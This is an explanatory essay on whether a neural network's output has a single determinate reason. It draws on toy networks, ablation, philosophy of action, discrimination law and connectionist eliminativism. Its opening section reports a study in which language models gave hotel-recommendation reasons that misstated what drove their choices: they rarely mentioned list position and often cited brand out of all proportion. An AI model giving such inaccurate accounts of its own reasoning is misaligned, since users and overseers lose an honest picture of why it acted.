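# Whether a Neural Network's Choice Has One Determinate Reason

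## The question, and a small example to test it on

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a written question, into an output through a very large number of small numerical steps. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are built on such networks, and people now ask them for advice on everything from software to holidays. When asked for a reason for its advice, a language model can give one, usually citing one or two considerations. But the calculation behind the advice usually combined a great many influences, and often no single one settled the outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether one of those influences was still *the* reason for the output, and about whether it makes sense to ask a model to report it.

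Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which of several hotels to book. It recommends one, and when the traveller asks why, it answers that the price was good. A good price would justify the choice, but the traveller may want to know whether price was the reason the assistant chose that hotel. Some researchers write as though a single attribute can be that reason. *FIRE* (2025), a proposal for recommendation systems that explain their own output, gives an example of a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what produced the output. The example begins "You'll enjoy this hotel because it has a well-equipped gym", and apart from the gym it mentions only that exercise matters to the user.

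Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) measured something close to the traveller's case in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* They gave twelve language models sets of five invented hotels and asked for one recommendation, with a reason of a sentence or two. They randomly varied guest rating, price, number of reviews, eco-certification and several other attributes, along with each hotel's place in the list, so they could estimate the average effect of each directly from the choices. Rating and price mattered most. The top rating raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points over the lowest, and the highest price cut it by 30.0 points. First place in the list, which carries no information about the hotel, had about the same effect as a price cut of $12 a night. The stated reasons matched these effects only roughly. List position accounted for 4.1 per cent of the measured influence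 but appeared in at most 0.7 per cent of any model's reasons. One model cited the hotel's brand in up to 55 per cent of its reasons, although brand accounted for 2 per cent of the influence.

A one-sentence reason might properly omit a factor with a small share of the influence. More importantly, these effects are averages over thousands of choices. They show that price sways these models in general, but not whether it was the reason for recommending this hotel to this traveller, when the hotel also had a high rating and an eco-label. That question is about a single output, and we can raise it with a far smaller network.

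### How a network turns inputs into an output

A network consists of simple calculating units and the connections between them. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and converts the sum into its own activation by a simple rule, such as a threshold below which the unit stays at zero.

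The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* illustrates the threshold in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* with a person deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. Good weather has a weight of 6, a willing companion 2 and nearby public transport 2, and the unit outputs "go" when the sum exceeds 5. Good weather alone is enough, while the other two together give only 4, so almost everyone would readily call the weather the reason for going. The textbook then lowers the threshold to 3 and keeps the weights the same. On a day when all three are favourable, the sum is 10, but if the weather turned bad it would still be 4, and the unit would still output "go".

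Larger networks arrange their units in layers. Input units take in the data, one or more layers of hidden units process it, and output units give the result. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, example after example, to bring the output closer to the desired one. Most practical networks also replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, because training works best when a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. A network that has to recommend one hotel over another still needs a step that turns a difference in the sums into a difference in the choice, and the following example keeps only that step.

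### Five features and a threshold

A *feature* is a property of the input, or a pattern of activity inside the network, that can influence the output. Take a network with a single output unit and five features that favour a hotel, each either present (1) or absent (0). A good price has weight 3, a short distance to the centre has weight 2, and good reviews, breakfast and a pool have weight 1 each. The network recommends the hotel when

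3 × price + 2 × distance + reviews + breakfast + pool ≥ 5.

The hotel has all five features, so the total is 8 and the network recommends it. Removing the features one at a time gives the following results.

| Feature removed | Weight | Total without it | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 8 | yes |
| price | 3 | 5 | yes |
| distance | 2 | 6 | yes |
| reviews | 1 | 7 | yes |
| breakfast | 1 | 7 | yes |
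| pool | 1 | 7 | yes |

Removing any single feature does not change the outcome, even if that feature is price, which has the most weight and is the one the assistant named. Price alone is not enough for the outcome either, since it gives a total of 3. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one set of factors was enough to produce it.

*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of a network to see what changes. Researchers who study large networks seldom delete the part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they replace its activation with a reference value, such as zero, the average activation or random noise, and let the rest of the calculation run as normal. They then compute a necessity score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the network's performance after the ablation to its performance before. They average over many inputs,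 but we can also calculate the score for a single hotel, and the result depends on what counts as performance. If performance is the recommendation itself (1 for yes, 0 for no), the ratio for price is 1/1 and its necessity is 0. If performance is the total, the ratio is 5/8 and the necessity of price is 0.375. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how price affected the choice and the second measures how it affected the margin by which the hotel cleared the threshold.

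### When a feature has no place of its own

The hotel network is too tidy in one respect, because price has its own input and weight, so anyone can point to the part that deals with price. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a scheme with one computing element for each thing a "local representation". It contrasts this with a "distributed representation", in which each item is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many items. The paper concludes that nobody can point to the place where a network with distributed representations stores a particular memory.

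Both halves of that definition matter. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, drawing on the philosopher Tim van Gelder, notes that writers use "distributed" in different ways, and that one common use requires only that many units represent each item. If a hundred units all stood for price and nothing else, one could still identify them as the units for price. This becomes difficult when the same units also stand for other things.

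A small change to the hotel network shows this. The altered network has two hidden units, A and B, between the inputs and the output. A is price plus pool, B is price minus pool, and the final sum gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1. A hotel with only the good price sets both units to 1, for a total contribution of 2 + 1 = 3. A hotel with only the pool sets A to 1 and B to −1, for a contribution of 2 − 1 = 1. A hotel with both sets A to 2 and B to 0, for a contribution of 4. The altered network therefore gives the same total as the original for every hotel, although no connection into its output unit has a weight of 3 and neither hidden unit represents price alone.

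Ablating the units now gives different results from removing the features. Setting A to zero lowers the full hotel's total from 8 to 4, which is below the threshold, whereas removing the price or the pool would have made no difference. Setting B to zero changes nothing because B was already zero.

Trained networks develop codes of this kind without anyone designing them. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, developed two characteristic patterns of activity across all its hidden units, one for vowels and one for consonants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It had no hidden unit dedicated to either. Modern language models seem to share units among far more concepts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a capacity problem, in which a network with only thousands of dimensions in each layer appears to represent millions of concepts. The leading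 hypothesis, superposition, is that each concept has a direction in the space of possible activations and that these directions overlap slightly. The network can tolerate the interference because only a few concepts are active at any moment. A single unit in such a network may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script.

Researchers have not settled on one meaning for "feature" in these networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to: individual units, directions in activation space, elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the first, and parts of a circuit. In all four uses, a feature is something inside the model that an experimenter can intervene on. The question "which feature was the reason?" may therefore have different candidate answers depending on what the person asking means by "feature",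 even before anyone considers what counts as a reason.

### Three doubts that sound alike

Someone looking at the hotel network might say there is no telling what the reason for the recommendation was. The remark could express any of three doubts.

It could be a doubt about evidence. Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the available evidence fails to settle which answer is correct, although one may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other combinations. The question of what the shopper bought is still *determinate*, meaning that it has exactly one correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. A receipt would show how many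 oranges the shopper bought, but there was a definite number even if the receipt is lost.

The puzzle about networks is harder to blame on missing evidence, because anyone with a network's file can read every weight in it, even though people often call networks black boxes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point as precisely as they like. They compare this to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. They say researchers understand each part but still do not understand the system. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats the complete record of a network's calculation on one input as a valid explanation of the output, and even a formal proof that this input gives this output,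 but a poor explanation because it compresses nothing.

The complete record of the hotel network's choice is that 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and 8 is at least 5. Even knowing all of this, one can still wonder whether price was the reason. In large networks, researchers do face ignorance, since they have to discover the features before they can ask what any of them did. But ignorance of the parts cannot be the source of the puzzle, because the same puzzle arises in the hotel network, where we know every part.

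The remark might instead mean that the wording is *ambiguous*, which more precise wording would fix. "Bank", in an example from Barez and colleagues, can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The answer to "Is there a bank near here?" may be yes on one meaning and no on the other, so the question has no single answer until the speaker says which is meant. "The reason" might be ambiguous in the same way. If the traveller means the feature with the largest weight, the answer is price. If the traveller means the feature without which the network would not have recommended the hotel, there is no such feature. Each of these questions is clear, but "why did you recommend it?" could mean either.

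Or the sceptic may mean that there is nothing to be right about. *Indeterminacy* is the absence of any fact that would make one answer correct and its rivals wrong. Lady Macbeth says she has nursed a child, but Shakespeare never specifies how many children she had. The question of how many is clear, but research into medieval Scotland couldn't answer it for the character, because only the play could fix the number. If the hotel network is like this, an assistant that names either the price or the distance makes no mistake, but it also reports no fact about which of the two was the reason.

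Ambiguity and indeterminacy are hard to tell apart in practice because people who hold either view accept the same arithmetic. They disagree about whether the traveller wanted anything beyond answers to precise questions about weights and removals. On the ambiguity view, the traveller's question was just a loose way of asking one of those precise questions. On the indeterminacy view, the traveller wanted something more, a single consideration that decided the choice, and the network contains no such thing. Someone who thinks the question is determinate agrees that the traveller wanted something more, and has to say what in the network supplies it.

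## What makes a consideration the one a person acted on

As with neural networks, anyone who thinks that a person acted for one reason and not another has to say what makes that true. Much of the modern debate in the philosophy of action goes back to Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

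Suppose the traveller goes to a human travel agent, Maria, instead of an AI assistant. Maria recommends a hotel that has a good price and also pays her a commission. She wants to save her clients money and believes this hotel will do that. She also wants the commission and believes this hotel will pay it. Davidson calls each pair a "primary reason": a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Either pair would make the recommendation sensible from Maria's point of view. If she tells her client she chose the hotel for its price, she may be right about the price and sincere about wanting to save the client money, but still be wrong about why she chose it.

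So "because" has to mean more than that the person had beliefs and wants that would make the action reasonable. Many of Davidson's contemporaries, influenced by Wittgenstein's later work, thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. In an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, a driver raises his arm, and the movement makes sense once we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this but thought an explanation needed more. A driver might approach a turn, know that he should signal and how to do it, and then raise his arm to wave to a friend. The pattern would be complete, but signalling would not be why he raised his arm.

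Freitag, in *Reasons and 'because'*, also distinguishes two uses of "because". Someone who says "because the price is good" may be offering the price as an explanation, or may be expressing a belief that serves as their reason, without describing that belief. Maria may be doing the second when she talks to her client. But a client who asks whether the price was really her reason wants her to describe her reason, and her description could be false.

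### Causes, patterns and readings

Davidson answered that the primary reason is the cause of the action. If Maria's wish to save her client money produced the recommendation, and her wish for a commission played no part, then the price was her reason. The view was unpopular in 1963. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning a consensus that reasons could not be causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant.

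The causal view still has critics. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, holds that several philosophers have met Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes, and offers a different argument for the causal view. People often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. This is evidence that reasons cause actions in general, but it doesn't show which of Maria's two reasons caused her action.

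On the causal account, there is a fact about whether each consideration helped produce the recommendation, even if nobody, including Maria, can discover it. The account also allows that more than one did. If both wishes contributed, she had two reasons, and asking which one was *the* reason wrongly assumes there was only one. Asking which reason was stronger is ambiguous, since the stronger reason could be the one with more causal strength or the one the person considers the better ground for acting. Davidson argued in a 1969 essay on weakness of will that these need not be the same.

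Davidson himself raised a further difficulty in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go *for* that reason, because he did not let go intentionally. A reason must therefore cause an action in the right way to be the reason the person acted on, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is. For a network, we can get a complete list of the causes of a choice, but the list would not settle whether any of them caused it in the right way.

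On a second account, a person's reason depends on what they would do in other circumstances. Gilbert Ryle, whom Davidson discusses, said that a man boasts from vanity if his boasting fits a general truth about him, that whenever he sees a chance to win admiration and envy, he does what he thinks will win them. Maria recommends a hotel that has a good price and pays a commission. To apply Ryle's account to her, we ask whether she would still have recommended the hotel if it had paid no commission, and whether she would have if its price had been poor. The two answers give four possible patterns.

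| Good price, no commission | Poor price, commission | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| recommends | does not | the price was her reason |
| does not | recommends | the commission was her reason |
| recommends | recommends | either was enough |
| does not | does not | she needed both |

There is a fact about which row describes Maria, but only the first two rows pick out a single reason. In the other two, the dispositional account fully describes her tendencies without identifying a single reason she acted on.

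The causal and dispositional accounts can also conflict. Suppose Maria always checks the price first and looks up the commission only when the price is poor. She belongs in the third row, since either a good price or a commission would be enough. But on this occasion the price was good and she never looked up the commission, so on the causal account the price was her reason. Davidson mentions a related complaint against Ryle, that a man may boast from vanity just once. A defender of the dispositional account could reply that only Maria's dispositions at the moment of choice matter. The defender must then decide which alternatives to consider, because Maria might turn down a commission of €10 on a bad hotel but accept one of €500, and the two cases put her in different rows.

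The third account starts from how we make sense of a person as a whole, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) summarises this as treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. A good player predicts its next move by ranking the legal moves from wisest to least wise and expecting one of the top few, not by following the electrons. For Dennett, if this works well enough, the computer has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, and they need not correspond to separate items inside it.

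In his later essays, Davidson stressed that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a person only by holding that person to standards of rationality. But he still thought that reasons cause actions, so he was an interpretivist about which attitudes a person has and a causalist about what makes a reason the one the person acted on.

On a purely interpretive account, Maria's reason is the one she has on the best overall reading of her. Often one reading is clearly better. If she regularly hides cheaper hotels that pay her nothing, it would be perverse to say that she puts her clients' savings first. But two readings might tie. She might care about her clients and be glad of the commission, or she might be after commissions and look after her clients so that they come back. If both readings fit everything she does and would do, and make equally good sense of it, the interpretivist says there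 is no further fact about which is right. Dennett accepts this result in "Real Patterns" (1991). A causal theorist would say that the evidence underdetermines her reason, and might hope that a good enough brain scan would settle it. For the interpretivist, a scan could matter only if it made one reading better.

### The honest shopkeeper

Moral philosophers have long argued about mixed motives, because many think that the worth of an action depends on its motive. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children. Kant supposes that he does this because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so in Kant's view his action has no moral worth.

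Kant also thought that nobody can be certain of their own motives, since self-love may be the real motive behind what looks like duty. He assumed that there was a fact about what the motive was, and doubted only whether a person's evidence could settle it.

A harder case is a shopkeeper who has both motives, each enough by itself to make him honest. Richard Henson's "What Kant Might Have Said" (1979) distinguishes two ways of awarding moral worth in such cases. The first, like a soldier's fitness report, gives the honest act worth if respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever the other motives. The second, like a citation for bravery in battle, gives the act worth only if duty had to prevail without help from inclination. The shopkeeper passes the first test and fails the second. Neither test requires finding out which motive "really" produced his honesty.

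The fitness report is a dispositional test, and Barbara Herman's "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981) identifies a weakness in it. If we take away the shopkeeper's interest in profit, duty is enough to keep him honest. But if that interest remains and honesty starts to cost him money, the profit motive may outweigh duty. His honesty today then seems to depend on the luck that honesty is profitable. We could require that duty would outweigh other motives in all circumstances, but hardly anyone would meet that standard, and it seems wrong to deny a person credit for an easy honest act because they would be dishonest under terrible pressure.

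Herman's solution was to separate having a motive from acting on it. The shopkeeper may want the profit, and know that honesty will bring it, without acting on that motive. His act has moral worth if duty was the interest that determined what he did.

This answer is attractive, but it assumes the fact in question, which is what motive the shopkeeper acted on. A causal theorist can say that he acted on the motive that produced the act, which works if only one motive was operating. An interpretivist can say that he acted on the motive that makes the best sense of how he deliberates and what would make him reconsider, which works if one reading is best. If both motives were operating, or two readings tie, Herman's distinction requires a fact that neither account supplies. Henson's fitness report doesn't depend on such a fact, but it ranks the shopkeeper by what he would have done in other circumstances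 rather than by why he acted.

### How courts choose a test

Judges must rule on a case even when the motives were mixed. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the courts have had to decide what "because of" requires.

Ann Hopkins, the plaintiff in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. Partners had praised her work, but some had complained that she was harsh with staff. One called her "macho", and the partner who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The firm appeared to have both a lawful reason for its decision, the complaints about how she treated staff, and an unlawful one, her failure to fit a stereotype of women.

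The firm wanted the Supreme Court to require a *but-for cause*, a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, refused. He imagined two forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone. Neither is a but-for cause, so on the firm's approach the movement would seem to have no cause. Under his rule, Hopkins had to show that her sex played a motivating part. The firm could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

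Brennan also defined a motivating part. If someone had asked the employer for its reasons at the moment of the decision and it had answered truthfully, one reason would have been that the candidate was a woman. This defines a motive by an honest report of it. The definition works if the employer knows its own reasons, but it doesn't explain what would make the report true.

Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, an employer breaks the law if sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if there were other motives. Proof that the employer would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the employee can recover. But in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that "because of" in the age discrimination law requires a but-for cause. So a decision with two motives, each sufficient on its own, can be unlawful if the bad motive concerned sex but lawful if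 it concerned age.

A decision can have more than one reason under the but-for test, as *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) shows. Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county after he joined a gay softball league. In the majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the test is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Outcomes often have several but-for causes, as when one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal, and both may have caused the crash. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, would have kept him if he had been a woman. His sex was therefore a but-for cause of the firing, even though his sexual orientation was one too.

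Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that such an employer would also dismiss a woman attracted to women, so the employer objects to orientation and not to sex. The two justices could agree about what the employer would do in each of these cases. They disagreed about what to hold fixed when imagining the employee as the other sex: whom the employee is attracted to, or whether the employee is gay.

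In the hotel network from the previous section, none of the five features meets the legal test for a but-for cause of the recommendation. If contributing to the total is enough to meet the test for a motivating factor, all five meet it, including the pool.

Congress and the courts stipulated which question to ask, partly on grounds of policy, such as who should bear the burden of proof. The answer then had to be settled by evidence, since a judge can't stipulate whether the firm would have made a man with Hopkins's record a partner. This fits the view that "the reason" is ambiguous and that each precise version has its own answer. Someone who believes in a single real reason could object that courts use these tests only because the real reason is hard to prove, and the legal history doesn't rule that out. But the courts did manage to assign responsibility for mixed decisions without identifying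 a single real reason.

### Whether a classifier has reasons at all

All of this concerned people, who clearly act for reasons. Whether machines do is still disputed in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to explain the output of opaque systems. Much of the dispute concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject".

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think that classifiers can have reasons. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager, whose software leaves a candidate called April off its shortlist, although he had rated her among the top three. Unless he knows the software's reasons, he can't tell whether it has detected something he missed or is biased against her, so he can't responsibly decide whether to trust its assessment or his own.

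A motivating reason is normally a consideration that the agent takes to count in favour of an action. Baum and colleagues propose a "functional picture" of motivating reasons that requires no awareness. On their view, a piece of information is the system's reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, and the system reasons in a minimal sense if it is disposed to move from certain information to certain recommendations. This combines the causal and dispositional accounts.

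A consideration's role in a decision matters as well as its effect on the outcome. Suppose April went to Yale, but her mother bribed the university to admit her, and the software would have recommended April if not for the bribe. Even if Herbert knows this, he doesn't know whether the software counted the bribe against April's character or just stopped counting Yale in her favour. He might agree with only one of these. A but-for test can't distinguish them, but an explanation by reasons is supposed to.

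Baum and colleagues admit that a network may store its reasons in a distributed form that people cannot access, and that some systems may have no reasoning process at all. They therefore propose approximation. One existing tool, LIME, fits a simpler model to a network's behaviour on inputs like the one in question and explains that model instead. They add that explanations of human actions usually mention only one or a few relevant reasons, and that explanations of a machine's outputs can do the same. This is reasonable advice on how to explain an output, but they also say that relevance may depend on the recipient's aims and background knowledge. If so, two users could properly receive different answers about the same output, and neither answer would identify a single reason that explains it for everyone.

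Zerilli uses the interpretive account to defend explanations that cite reasons. He argues that human brains are opaque too, yet we don't scan town councillors' brains to find out why they banned tall buildings. We accept the two or three considerations that influenced the majority. If a machine takes over a human decision-maker's job, the same standard should apply unless there is a special reason against it. A short explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often good enough if it also lets us predict what the system will do.

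For example, a network that assesses prisoners for parole might have learned a rule that anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness is high-risk. If we treat this rule as one of its beliefs, we can predict that it will not count an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as high-risk on those grounds. Zerilli also says that two variables, age and number of previous convictions, are enough to predict the output of a risk-assessment tool with 137 variables. The study behind this claim, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in 2018, showed only that a two-variable model was about as accurate as the tool at predicting reoffending, and two equally accurate models can disagree about individual prisoners.

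Even if a model did match every output, we could not tell from it which factor actually decided the case, because another short list of "beliefs" might match the outputs equally well. Zerilli can accept this, since he does not require an explanation to represent the network's inner states faithfully.

One reply to the comparison with human brains is that people often regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they give, as *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues. Once Maria has told a client that she goes by price, she may take more care to do so next time. The explanations that systems generate for a classifier's decisions do not affect its later decisions in this way. This makes people's explanations more reliable as guides to what they will do, but Maria's later consistency would not make her account of the first recommendation true.

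Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explanations of a classifier's decisions do not give its reasons. On a causal or dispositional account, having a motivating reason involves taking something to count in favour of an action, and it is unclear how a classifier's internal states could do this. On an interpretive account, an explanation must show why the decision seemed good from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why this consideration should matter here, and the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. Graff thinks classifiers and the tools that explain them fail these conditions. He would call the tools' results causal explanations, and he warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on them too much.

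The hotel network illustrates this. Maria can explain that the price matters because her client is on a tight budget, but we can say only that the network gives price a weight of 3. The argument is less decisive for language models, which readily answer follow-up questions, though their answers may not meet Graff's requirement of accuracy. His dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, adds an argument that would apply to language models too: AI systems do not have moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the common activities and reactions that give words their meaning. If that is right, no discovery about a network's internals would show that it had such reasons.

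The other side has since strengthened its claim. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. The summary of Schmidt's talk in Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) goes further than Zerilli, describing such explanations as genuine descriptions of what drives a system's outputs and not just convenient fictions. For some purposes the dispute may not matter. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that legal explanations must give reasons that justify a decision, which a system without motives could still do. But that would not help April if she suspected that her race was the actual reason and the justification came afterwards.

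It is also possible to find reasons in a network without looking for the one it acted on. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each artificial neuron as a reason for believing various propositions, with a numerical strength for each. The strength is

½ × log (odds of the proposition after taking the neuron into account ÷ odds before).

In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, one neuron favours "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112. To check that the strengths reflect how the network works, researchers took images of a given digit and reversed the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it. For every digit except 1, the network then no longer recognised the digit in any of the images. Attempts to make it identify the image as a particular wrong digit succeeded about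 60 per cent of the time for most digits.

These strengths are definite numbers once a researcher chooses a sample of inputs and a starting probability for each. Many neurons contribute to the output, so the strengths do not identify one neuron as the reason for it.

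## The 1990 argument that the question makes no sense for distributed networks

Davidson thought there was a fact about which of Maria's reasons caused her recommendation. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) accepted that people ordinarily assume there are such facts. But they argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, no such facts exist, because nothing in the network could make it true that one stored belief influenced an output and another did not.

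"Connectionism" is the project of explaining the mind with neural networks, and "folk psychology" is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. "Eliminativism" about something is the view that it does not exist, which is what nearly everyone now believes about witches. Stich had already argued in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if connectionist models succeeded widely, they would have radical consequences for folk psychology. The 1990 paper supported this with two small networks.

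### What people assume about beliefs

The first premise describes how people ordinarily think of beliefs. According to Ramsey and colleagues, people assume that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that someone can gain or lose one while keeping the rest. People also assume that beliefs have meaning, and that they help cause other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions together *propositional modularity*.

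Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have had this belief without many others about cars, keys and refrigerators, but once he has those, he can gain or lose this one by itself. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that even this claim is too strong, because a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She still accepts something close to the 1990 argument's premise.

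Two further examples concern causal roles. Alice goes to her office wanting to send some e-mail, which she can do from there, and to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks will be in. Either desire could have taken her there. In everyday thinking, she may have gone because of one, the other or both, and which it was is an empirical matter. Her desire to send e-mail may have had no influence that day, although it would have brought her in if she hadn't wanted to see her assistant.

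The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from either belief or from both. Ramsey and colleagues say that, on the everyday view, the question of which beliefs he inferred it from "typically has a determinate answer".

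The everyday view they describe allows "both" as an answer, so it requires only that there is usually a fact about whether a given belief played a part, not that there is a single reason. If their argument works, it therefore rules out both a single reason for an output and any list of the stored beliefs that contributed to it.

Older models of memory fit the everyday view well. In a semantic network like those developed by the psychologists Collins and Quillian, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A question sets off activation that spreads along the links. A researcher can delete one proposition without affecting the others, or check whether a particular search reached the node for "cats have paws".

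### Networks A and B

The second premise is that some neural networks have no such parts. Ramsey and colleagues restrict this premise to networks that store information across many weights and whose individual hidden units don't stand for anything in particular. They also require that researchers offer the network as an account of thinking itself. If a researcher says that a network is only the hardware on which a semantic network runs, the network is compatible with the existence of beliefs.

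Network A, which they built as an illustration, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and sorted true sentences from false ones. Each sentence was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They trained the network with backpropagation, a standard training method, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

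If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are fixed numbers that the hidden and output units add to their sums. Nobody can point to the particular weights and biases that store the information that dogs have fur. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" each switch on eight input units, six of them shared, so 24 of the 32 connections that carry activity from the input units for one sentence also do so for the other. Both sentences then use the same four connections to the output.

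In a semantic network, we could check the node to find out whether the stored information that cats have fur played a part when the network accepted "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues say that for Network A "it simply makes no sense to ask" this, because each weight helps to store many propositions and each output uses many weights.

Network B had the same design as Network A and was trained on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the added sentence would appear as a new node. Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and according to the paper, no identifiable part of Network B corresponded to the new sentence.

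They also used the two networks to argue about kinds. Psychologists generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur, which assumes that these people have something in common. Networks A and B both store that information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but the authors said these networks share no feature that connectionist theory could use in a generalisation.

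The argument is about stored information, but the hotel network's features were properties of the input. We can still switch off an input unit and observe the effect, so we can still ask whether a hotel's good price influenced a recommendation. According to the argument, it makes no sense to ask whether a separate stored item, such as the belief that travellers like low prices, contributed. But on Davidson's account, a reason consists of a want and a belief, so the information that the price is good would be only part of a reason.

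### From no discrete parts to no beliefs

The full argument runs as follows.

1. People ordinarily take beliefs to be discrete, meaningful states that are active in some episodes of thinking and inactive in others.
2. Networks like A and B have no such states.
3. So if the best account of human memory is a network of this kind, people have no states like the beliefs that folk psychology describes.
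4. The difference is so great that we should then conclude that there are no beliefs, instead of concluding that beliefs are unlike what we thought.

The last step needs its own defence, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, not that there were no planets. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they know of no general rule for telling these cases apart and that the decision is a "judgment call", but they think beliefs would turn out not to exist, as phlogiston did.

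Ramsey, Stich and Garon don't claim that human memory is such a network, and thought it too early to tell. They argue only that if it is, there are no beliefs as folk psychology conceives them. Someone who is certain that beliefs exist can use the same argument to conclude that human memory is not such a network. They expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who were critics of connectionism, to welcome this use of it.

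Critics objected that Networks A and B are toys that could never learn hundreds of thousands of propositions. They added that the networks need retraining to learn a single new fact, while Henry needs to hear only once where the keys are. The paper's reply is that if this disqualifies the networks as models of memory, its conditional is still true, because the "if" clause is false. The objection about size is weaker now, since language models can answer questions about far more than hundreds of thousands of facts.

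An artificial network clearly fits a connectionist description, but researchers still have to find out whether it stores information without discrete parts. The most important objection to the paper concerns how anyone could know that.

### Three places to look for beliefs

Some critics suggested that Networks A and B might contain a discrete code that nobody had noticed. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that someone looking at the memory could hardly say where the sentence was, but a person who knew the system could still erase exactly that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument to rule out such a code in their networks, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their case. They reply that the critics have to show that such a code is likely, not just possible.

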